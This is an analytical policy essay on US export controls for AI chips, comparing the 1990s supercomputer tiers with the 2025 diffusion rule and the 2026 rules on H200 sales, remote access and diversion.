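The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is large once chip speed is taken into account. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates, Huawei would reach only 6 percent of Nvidia's total. Epoch's estimate for Huawei looks a little optimistic next to IDC's count, since Huawei would need to ship over 900,000 chips in the second half of the year to meet it.

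Memory is the main constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and estimated that Huawei needed at most 20,000. SMIC is still a slow supplier. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with around three at TSMC, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. HBM is much scarcer, and Epoch's estimate for 2026 depends heavily on where Huawei gets its memory:

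| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Samsung HBM from stockpiles, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, Huawei also had a reserve of more than 2.9 million TSMC-made logic dies, which it obtained by getting around the controls. Like India's Param, many of Huawei's "domestic" chips contained foreign parts. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

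Whether Huawei's chips are comparable to Nvidia's depends on the task. The Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But the speed of running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, the better version of the Ascend 950, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also links thousands of chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each, although it hasn't published enough data to show how well this works. A hospital chatbot could run on Ascend chips without much loss, but a company training a frontier model on them would be at a serious disadvantage.

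Xu said in October 2026 that Huawei was supplying chips to only a limited number of foreign customers and had no plans to expand abroad for now because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Глава Huawei*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews. Huawei has since begun to rent out computing power instead. Its cloud division opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

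A middle-group country under the 2025 diffusion rule could have imported 50,000 H100-equivalents through licensed sales. To get another 50,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, it would need about 99,000 Ascend 950s, or 6 percent of Huawei's 2026 AI chip production. Beijing could supply that many chips to one or two countries if it wanted to make a political point, but not to a hundred countries.

This could change by 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. If it exported a tenth of them, it could supply 24 to 36 countries with 50,000 each. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but a cap fixed at the 2025 level would be much less effective, because a capped country could get as much computing power from Huawei as the cap allowed.

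### The United States sells China what it would have rationed to others

In January 2026, BIS issued a rule introducing case-by-case review, which gave China a legal way to buy better chips than its own. The rule covers chips already on sale in the United States that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

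| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| *Limits of the January 2026 rule* | *21,000* | *6,500* |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 |

The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any American order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, usually by sampling. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

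The rule also caps total shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50 percent of the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If American customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. Unlike the 2025 country allocations, this cap rises with the US market without BIS having to revise it. But because it applies to each product separately and counts chips instead of computing power, the cap on an older chip stops rising once American customers move on to newer models.

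The principle in the 1990s was to control computers faster than those buyers could get elsewhere. BIS did nearly the opposite in January 2026 when it eased controls on the H200, which has twice the TPP of Huawei's best chip. Its stated aim was to protect American leadership in AI, and the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities below those of the United States. The policy also fits the commercial argument of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who says export controls handed a $50 billion market to Huawei.

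China has taken few of the chips so far. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). That is 12 times the country allocation that the diffusion rule would have given India or Poland for three years.

The old cap would be hard to justify to those governments now. BIS could still argue for limiting the newest chips, because the allocation covered every model and China can't legally buy a B300. It could also argue that a Chinese company is easier to watch in Shanghai than behind a shell company in Malaysia, although the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad. But a limit on H200-class chips in friendly countries makes little sense if an adversary can order them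 by the hundred thousand. Any new cap on those countries would have to exclude older models or be much higher.

### Did the controls create China's chip industry?

James Lewis, the former Commerce official who sees the 1990s as a warning, predicts that controls will leave China with a stronger AI and chip industry. Chinese output has risen since the controls began, which fits his prediction. But Beijing was also funding a chip industry during that time, so we can't tell from the rise alone whether the controls or the funding caused it.

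The origins of China's chip industry, at least, can't be a response to the first broad American controls on AI chips, which came in 2022. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan a year later. Huawei released the software for its Ascend chips in 2018, a year before Washington put the company on its trade blacklist. China also became the leading producer of solar panels and batteries without an American ban on foreign sales of them to China, so its industrial policy can work without that kind of push.

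The controls could still have sped up Huawei's progress, and customers' behavior is better evidence of this. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia when they had the choice. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. By the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek had worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and was publishing tools to help others use them. Weak software had been one of Huawei's greatest problems, and the shortage of Nvidia chips gave China's best AI developers a reason to help fix it.

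Investors also expect US restrictions to increase demand for Chinese chips. Shares in Chinese chip suppliers rose sharply in late November 2026 as the United States tightened its restrictions, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). But investors may be wrong about how many chips these companies can make.

If the controls were the main reason for buying Chinese chips, demand should have moved back to Nvidia when BIS relaxed them in its January 2026 rule. Instead, Beijing held up the H200s. Beijing may have wanted its own industry all along and would have protected it in any case, or it may have concluded from the controls that it shouldn't rely on American supply. ServerNews reports that Chinese officials began pressing companies to buy domestic chips after Washington banned the H20, a weaker Nvidia model, in 2025. Xu makes the same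 argument to customers, saying that Huawei's chips are slower than imported ones but their supply is guaranteed. Both explanations predict that Beijing would hold up the H200s, so the holdup doesn't show which is right.

Lewis's prediction, however, is about the strength of the industry, which depends on more than demand. The same controls that sent customers to Huawei also cut it off from TSMC's factories, Korean memory and the best lithography machines. Without the controls, Huawei would have faced more competition from Nvidia but could have made better chips in larger numbers. A proper test of the prediction would require estimating how much Huawei would have produced in that case. The figures for 2026 suggest that the controls have increased demand for Chinese chips much more than supply. Lewis would keep the restrictions on chip-making equipment, which do much to limit that supply.

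For the middle group, India's experience in the 1980s is a closer parallel than China's. India had a few skilled institutes and a grievance about access, but no advanced chip factories. It built a useful computer that still depended on foreign processors. A country that tried the same with AI chips today would need TSMC to manufacture its design, and TSMC would need American permission if the foreign direct product rule covered the chip. A country under the cap would also have had less reason to try than India did, because it could still have bought the best chips, up to about 15,000 B300s if it used its whole allocation on them.

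## Whether the United States could tell who was using exported computers

In the 1990s, American officials usually knew where an exported computer was going but rarely knew what its buyer did with it. They learned of the most serious diversions because a Russian minister boasted about them. AI chips are harder to track because a customer in one country can rent chips in another without taking possession of them. A November 2026 rule requires a license for some of this renting but, like the 1996 rule, relies on sellers to find out who their customers are.

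### Sellers decided which buyers were civilian

Under the 1996 rule, companies exporting computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries decided whether a customer was civilian or military. A company that judged its customer to be civilian could ship immediately and report the sale afterwards in a quarterly return. If it judged the customer to be military, it had to apply for a license and might lose the sale.

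BXA published a list of warning signs and offered to look into doubtful customers if a company asked. But GAO reported that some officials and people in the industry had concluded that companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military users in parts of Tier 3, particularly China. A computer company's sales office had little chance of finding out that a university laboratory also worked on missiles, though an intelligence agency might know.

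The sales records had gaps too. GAO found that one company had named only one intermediary although it used several resellers. Another had collected statements from its resellers instead of from the users, and listed the purpose of several computers as "resale". A third required its resellers by contract to identify the final users, so better records were possible.

### American computers in Russian and Chinese laboratories

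In January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced that Russia had bought fast computers from IBM and Silicon Graphics to help maintain its nuclear arsenal. Physics Today wrote in 1998 that without this boast, the United States might never have known about the sales.

The investigation found that IBM's Moscow subsidiary had sold 17 RS/6000 computers to Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, with the help of two Russian companies. Arms Control Association's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998) gives the total price as $2.1 million. Miller's *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (1998), citing court papers, reports that the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters the computers were for oil field research. The subsidiary admitted that it had reason to believe they would be used for nuclear weapons work.

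Silicon Graphics sold four machines to Chelyabinsk-70, the other main Russian weapons laboratory, without applying for an export license. The company said it had understood that they were for environmental research (Silicon Graphics 1997). At almost the same time, the White House refused applications from IBM and Hewlett-Packard for licenses to sell similar computers to the same laboratory, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

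Two more cases involved China. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* reported that Silicon Graphics had sold a computer about twice as powerful as the Russian ones to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and said the academy was helping to develop long-range missiles. The academy also does a lot of civilian science, so this sale is harder to judge. In the other case, a Sun Microsystems computer reached the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a Chinese military research site, through a Hong Kong dealer called Automated Systems.

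| Seller | Recipient | Machines | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM East Europe/Asia | Arzamas-16, Russia | 17, in September and November 1996 | Guilty plea in July 1998; $8.5 million criminal fine and $171,000 civil penalty |
| Silicon Graphics | Chelyabinsk-70, Russia | 4, in 1996 | Guilty plea to two felonies, announced in January 2003; $1 million criminal fine |
| Silicon Graphics | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1, in spring 1996 | On China, the 2003 settlement mentions only failures to report exports |
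| Automated Systems | Changsha Institute, China | 1 | $22,000 civil penalty in fiscal 2004; no dealings with the institute without permission |

Silicon Graphics also paid a $182,000 civil penalty for the Russian sales, illegal exports to Israel and the missing reports, according to BIS.

Russia refused to return the IBM machines. It later moved 16 of them from the weapons laboratory to a civilian computing center under an agreement with the US Energy Department (Arms Control Association, *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*).

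The two Russian laboratories had designed most of the Soviet Union's nuclear warheads, so identifying them as weapons sites took no secret intelligence. When the sales became public, a Commerce Department spokesperson said that checking the government's list of denied buyers wasn't enough and that the law required exporters to know their customers, according to the Arms Control Association. If the system missed such obvious buyers, it probably missed less famous ones too, and no minister would have announced most of those purchases.

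### What advance notice and visits achieved

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998 by requiring exporters to notify BXA of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3, including sales to civilian buyers. The requirement took effect on February 3, 1998. BXA's press release, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *High Performance Computers* (1998), described the procedure. BXA passed each notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency within 24 hours. If nobody objected within ten days, the exporter could ship; otherwise, the notice became a license application.

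This partly reversed the 1996 change. The exporter still screened the customer, but officials could now compare the buyer's name with intelligence the exporter had never seen.

The notices stopped a small number of sales. By the end of September 1998, officials had decided 11 of the cases that began with an objection. They approved eight, worth $1.5 million, and denied three, worth $1 million, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers (Section 742.12)*. Those three were half of the license applications for fast computers that the department denied that fiscal year. Without the new procedure, the exporters could have shipped all 11 orders without a license. But a license for a Tier 3 buyer routinely took more than 90 days, so an objection could delay a harmless customer's order by several months.

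The act also required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a Tier 3 country. Visits had been rare until then. GAO counted 20 by embassy staff over three years and another 19 by special teams from Washington in 1997. American companies had sold 96 such machines to China and India alone between January 1996 and September 1997. China had allowed no visits, although it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998. Britain, France and Germany didn't admit American inspectors either, but they did the checks themselves and passed on the results.

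A visit could rule out one kind of diversion by showing that a computer was still at the address on the export papers, but it couldn't show what the computer was doing. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide the real work, and that the visitors had no training in computers. Experts could have analyzed the data inside the machine, but that would have been expensive and intrusive.

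Export licenses could restrict who used a computer, require the exporter to check its logs, allow inspections at short notice or provide for remote electronic monitoring. But Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had never made a short-notice visit and did no remote monitoring. They considered all of this the exporter's job.

The Commerce Department expected diversion to become easier as computers got smaller and cheaper and needed less maintenance, but it thought very large computers would remain controllable. AI hardware fits both predictions. A data center large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand, but the servers inside are small enough to ship anywhere.

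### Diverted AI chips

Nobody knows how many controlled AI chips have reached China illegally. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024. Their middle estimate, 140,000, is nearly three times the diffusion rule's allocation for an entire middle-group country.

Prosecutions account for only a small part of this. One of the larger cases ended in October 2025, when the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 per chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or less than 4 percent of the middle estimate for 2024.

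BIS has collected much larger sums from established companies, but for other goods. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) lists a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials in February 2026 for sending chip-making equipment to China through South Korea. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems paid a $95 million penalty for exports of chip design technology to Chinese organizations that build supercomputers for the military. Such companies keep records and expect to stay in business, so BIS can find and punish their violations long afterward, whereas a small trading company may no longer exist by the time investigators arrive.

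Other suspected cases remain unresolved. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that B300 chips, which are too powerful for China to buy legally, were found in a data center used by China Telecom.

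### Counting chips after they arrive

BXA could apply the 1996 limits without knowing where a computer went after the sale. The 2025 country allocations depended on knowing this, because they capped a country's stock of chips.

Suppose buyers in Malaysia had used up their allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents, and smugglers had then taken 10,000 of the chips to China. The published total for Malaysia would still have been 50,000, because the smugglers would have had every reason not to report the move. Honest Malaysian companies could have bought no more, and China would have had 10,000 chips that officials thought were still in Malaysia. Owners who lawfully resold chips abroad did have a reason to report it, because those chips stopped counting toward the allocation.

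The diffusion rule gave officials some means of keeping an up-to-date count of the largest operators' chips. BIS's text for the validated end user program required a universal validated end user to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another. The company could keep no more than 25 percent of its advanced chips outside the top group of countries, counting those owned by its parents and subsidiaries. To check that percentage, officials would have needed a reliable inventory of a global company's hardware, a much larger task than the few dozen visits they had managed in the 1990s.

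### Renting computing power from abroad

A company can use chips without importing them. It can rent time in a foreign data center, send its data there over a network, train a model and copy the weights home. Under the old controls, companies based in China could do this legally in several Southeast Asian countries, according to A&O Shearman.

Officials in the 1990s knew that people could use computers remotely. The clause that barred Tier 4 nationals from using exported machines also covered remote use, and licenses could set conditions on access. But the clause didn't apply to Tier 3, and in the known diversions the laboratories had taken delivery of the machines. A company that trains a chatbot has much less to keep secret than a weapons laboratory, which has good reason to keep its software and data in its own building, and many companies already keep their data on someone else's servers.

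BIS originally advised cloud companies that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. In January 2025 the diffusion rule restricted how much computing power buyers in the top group could rent to outsiders. When BIS dropped that rule in May 2025, it issued a warning, summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Supplying chips to a data center that trained AI models for companies from China or another arms-embargoed country would be a "red flag" for possible military or weapons use. A foreign company that did such training could end up on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

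Dropping the diffusion rule had left some doubt about whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore still needed a license to receive chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that such subsidiaries did need one, under a requirement dating from November 2023. They could still rent chips that someone else owned.

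### The 12 million TPP test

The rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. Its main test is whether a data center abroad provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to D:5-based companies. If it does, the exporter of its chips needs a license. A company is D:5-based if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates the limit to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which fits the B200. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the current administration uses for AI.)

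The limit is very low for frontier training, since 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. It makes more sense as a limit on efficient developers, because it is less than 40 percent of the roughly 2,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly used. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the diffusion rule's exception for small orders had let exporters ship more than twice as much computing power to a single buyer without a license. But that exception was never open to Chinese companies.

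A digital link between data centers is enough for BIS to count their capacity together, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). By contrast, the old CTP formula left out computers on an ordinary network.

An older rule also requires a license to export chips "for" a D:5-based company. BIS now interprets this broadly to include chips sent to a site where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight puts "clarification" in quotation marks when describing this interpretation, because some companies had read the requirement more narrowly. BIS has told companies that violated it to report themselves. Tom's Hardware reported that earlier in November, Nvidia had told data center operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

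The following examples show how the two tests work together, for a site in a country where chips don't otherwise need a license:

| Chips at the site | Chips one Chinese company rents | Does the exporter need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (9.5 million TPP, 60 percent of the site) | Yes, under the older requirement |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP, 10 percent) | Yes, under the new one |
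| 10,000 H100s | 500 (7.9 million TPP, 5 percent) | No |

BIS reviews license applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions don't apply. The one exclusion is for computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. A system that also generates text, images or other new content doesn't qualify. An exporter that uses the exclusion has to report the arrangement to BIS.

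### Who has to check the customers

An exporter must obtain information about how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows about a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the consequence a little more mildly, as a red flag the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

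The current standard is stricter than the 1996 rule. Silicon Graphics could say it understood that its machines were for environmental research. An exporter today needs records to support such a belief, and a customer's silence counts against the exporter.

The checks extend beyond the data center's direct customers. If a company from an unrestricted country rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one, the renter's use can count toward the limit. The exporter must therefore ask about the customers of the data center's customers. It's hard to see how a server manufacturer could verify the answers.

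The rule also applies after delivery. If a data center later begins to rent more than the limit to D:5-based companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, and the owner or operator needs a license, even if the operator had no part in the original import. Data centers that were already over the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to a data center that applies but has no license by then.

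In most of the world, though, BIS still has no equivalent of the notices Congress required in 1998. An exporter that concludes a data center in Poland has no significant Chinese customers can ship without first showing BIS the evidence. BIS can tell a company that particular shipments need a license, but it has to suspect a problem first.

### Countries where every shipment needs a license

BIS does see transactions beforehand in some countries, about 45 by Legal 500's count. These are the countries on three older lists of concern and the five that the November rule added as diversion risks: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

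For the five new countries, BIS considers how effectively each government controls exports and cooperates on enforcement. If a recipient is exempt because it or its ultimate parent is American, the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports could give BIS a better record of American companies' chips in the five countries than BXA ever had of computers in Tier 3.

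American operators are exempt only from the country requirement. If an American cloud company in Malaysia rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, the data center test also applies to it.

The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. In July 2026 BIS moved the country to a more favorable group, citing its military partnership with the United States and its commitments to prevent diversion and invest in American AI infrastructure. Most chip shipments there need a license, with a presumption of approval, but no license is needed if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved organizations. Holland & Knight calls this a new requirement of the November rule, while Legal 500 and Greenberg Traurig describe it as a continuation of the July terms.

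BIS also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower export control status for the country. Companies involved could be added to the Entity List.

### Chips made for unfamiliar designers

Another part of the rule covers factories that make chips to other companies' designs. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data center chips unless the manufacturer or packager can show otherwise. The rule removes some ways to rebut this presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is based in a country of concern or one of the five newly listed countries. Such designers generally need approved or authorized status. If a designer has neither status, the manufacturer needs a license to ship the chips to any destination.

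Huawei reportedly obtained 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, which shows that a factory that doesn't know its real customer can supply more computing power than any smuggler. The rule also burdens companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli chip designers can't qualify as authorized, so the rule will disrupt their business immediately unless they already have approved status.

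### What remains of the diffusion rule

The November rule formally rescinds the diffusion rule, but several of its ideas survive:

| Feature of the 2025 rule | Position since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Three country groups, with an allocation for each middle-group country | Dropped |
| License requirement for every country | Dropped; about 45 countries remain covered |
| Exceptions for top-group buyers and small orders | Dropped, since most of these buyers no longer need a license |
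| Universal and national validated end users | Dropped; the general validated end user program remains |
| Controls on the weights of advanced closed models | Dropped |
| Exception for companies that develop, make or store chips | Kept |
| Worldwide authority over AI chips made abroad with American technology | Kept |
| Different treatment for companies with a D:5-based parent | Kept from earlier rules and extended to remote customers |
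| Adding up TPP over many chips | Kept, but for what D:5-based companies rent instead of what a country owns |

Officials now need to know how much computing power companies based in D:5 countries use in each data center, instead of keeping an inventory of every country's chips. This is a smaller amount to measure, but it changes much faster, because a chip's users can change from one day to the next even if the chip stays in the same building for years.

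### Whether BIS may regulate a service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer is not an export, re-export or transfer in the ordinary sense, and BIS used to advise that it was not. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

The doubt is smallest for new shipments, because a chip that leaves the United States is an export and BIS has long required licenses when an exporter knows that the buyer intends a forbidden use. The doubt is greater for chips already abroad, because BIS treats a change of customer as a transfer even when the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. WilmerHale adds that the rule requires existing data centers to get a license within 90 days but doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift.

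BIS weakened its case by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A data center operator that challenged the rule in court could ask why BIS wanted a new law for a power it now claims it already had. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. Unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

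### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, a bill backed by some members of Congress, would require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms, chiefly a way to check where the chips are. GAO had a similar idea in 1998, when it recommended that the government consider physical changes to computers bound for Tier 3 so that buyers couldn't upgrade them past the limit.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server can't exceed

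d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometers away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. The check can therefore raise false alarms, but a prompt reply is strong evidence as long as the secret key is safe.

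The industry's trade association, SIA (2026), opposes the bill. It says its members want to prevent diversion but can't support a blanket requirement for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms, which it fears would damage trust in American chips. The requirement would do little about chips already abroad unless they can run the check too.

A location check can confirm where a computer is but not how it is used, which is the same limitation GAO found in the visits of the 1990s. It would have exposed the computers at Arzamas-16, which were in a city where they were not supposed to be. It would not detect a data center in Malaysia renting its chips to a Chinese developer, because the chips would still be at the location listed in the export papers. Location checks would therefore have been more useful for enforcing the country allocations of 2025 than they are for enforcing the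 rule that replaced them.

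## How allies and other governments reacted to being ranked

The diffusion rule offended governments that considered themselves close American allies, Poland's most of all. Several of them lobbied Washington for a higher rank or an exemption in the four months before the Commerce Department dropped the rule. They could hardly threaten to buy elsewhere, because no other supplier could have delivered comparable chips in quantity. The 1996 tiers lasted much longer, and the United States moved countries to less restrictive tiers as it raised the limits.

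### Moves between the 1990s tiers

When the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) raised the computer limits in August 1999, it also defined the tiers. Tier 1 was for close allies, Tier 2 for countries of minimal security concern, Tier 3 for countries that posed a potential proliferation or security concern, and Tier 4 for countries that supported terrorism. A country's tier was therefore an official American opinion of its government as well as a limit on computer exports to it.

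| Effective date | Countries | Move |
|---|---|---|
| August 3, 1999 | Brazil, Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | Tier 2 to Tier 1 |
| October 13, 2000 | Argentina | Tier 2 to Tier 1 |
| December 28, 2000 | Estonia | Tier 3 to Tier 2 |
| January 19, 2001 | All remaining Tier 2 countries | Merged into Tier 1 |
| May 19, 2001 | Lithuania | Tier 3 to Tier 1 |

BXA didn't explain why it chose the first four. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO in March 1999, and Brazil had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in September 1998, which would account for the timing.

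Leaving Tier 3 took longer, because the President had to send Congress a justification and then wait 120 days. Estonia finished its wait at the end of December 2000 and spent 22 days in Tier 2 before the tier was abolished.

BXA justified the merger by saying that the Tier 2 countries posed no proliferation or security threat to the United States. Somewhat oddly, a buyer in Burma or Somalia could now get a machine of any speed without a license under the computer rule, while Israel, an American ally, was still in Tier 3 with Russia, Pakistan and India. Israel, India and Pakistan had all stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably explains their rank.

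Being in Tier 3 mattered less each year. From January 2001, a civilian buyer in Israel, a Tier 3 country, could get an 85,000 MTOPS computer without a license. A week earlier, the limit for a buyer in South Korea, a Tier 2 country, had been 45,000 MTOPS.

India argued with Washington over the security conditions on its Cray weather computer, and Russia over the IBM computers it refused to return, but neither dispute was about rank. However, an Israeli or Indian diplomat who objected to Tier 3 in 1996 would probably have done so in private, whereas European ministries in 2025 published their protests online within days. Fewer public objections in the 1990s therefore wouldn't prove that governments minded less.

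### Other suppliers after CoCom

The United States drew up the tiers alone, so the tiers could keep fast computers from a country only if other suppliers also refused to sell. During the Cold War the United States coordinated such refusals through CoCom, which began in 1949 and dissolved in 1994. Members had to agree unanimously before any of them could sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. But Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom was not based on a treaty, and that only the United States, of its 17 members, controlled re-exports.

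Export controls among allies could fail badly. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer controls for machine tools, which helped it build quieter submarines. The Norwegian trade ministry had recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and its Japanese counterpart had recorded them as older models not restricted by CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls. The United States punished both suppliers but overlooked most other evasions.

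The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, was looser. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods and exchange information about sales, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's exports. Russia, which CoCom had targeted, was a founding member. The arrangement did not oblige Japan or Germany to adopt the American tiers.

The main suppliers still cooperated substantially with the United States. GAO found in 1998 that Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom controlled their own fast computers in much the same way, though foreign officials were less willing to enforce American re-export rules on American machines. The coordination also affected American policy. The Bureau of Export Administration raised its limit for certain computer software and technology to 33,000 MTOPS in October 2000, partly to match American obligations under the Wassenaar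 Arrangement.

By 2025 the multilateral arrangement had largely stopped working for new technology. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025) refers to a "blockade of multilateral export controls", and governments had begun to coordinate outside the arrangement. Galeev and Sastry repeat a former BIS chief's comparison of controls without allies to "damming half the river". That comparison is too pessimistic for AI chips, because nearly the whole supply passes through companies that depend on American technology. The foreign direct product rule let BIS impose its 2025 ranking without any other government's consent, and may also have made officials less careful about seeking it.

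### Ten EU members in, seventeen out

The 1996 rule put all 15 countries then in the European Union in Tier 1, and most of the countries that joined later reached it within five years. The 2025 rule split the Union, putting 10 of its 27 members in the top group: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The 17 left out included every country admitted since 2004, as Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) noted in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a paper for a Polish institute. The other four were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

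| Date | How many of today's 27 EU members had no limit |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 14 |
| August 1999 | 17 |
| January 2001 | 23 |
| May 2001 | 24 (all but Bulgaria, Croatia and Latvia) |
| January 2025 | 10 |

Fourteen of the 17 excluded countries belong to NATO. Ireland, which doesn't, was in the top group.

The European Commission responded on the day BIS released the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and argued that selling it chips without limits was in America's interest. Virkkunen and Šefčovič had already raised concerns with the outgoing Biden administration and looked forward to dealing with the next one.

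The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly objected to their countries' exclusion from the list in "Paragraph (a) to Supplement No.5 to Part 740" and warned of artificial divisions in the single market (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*).

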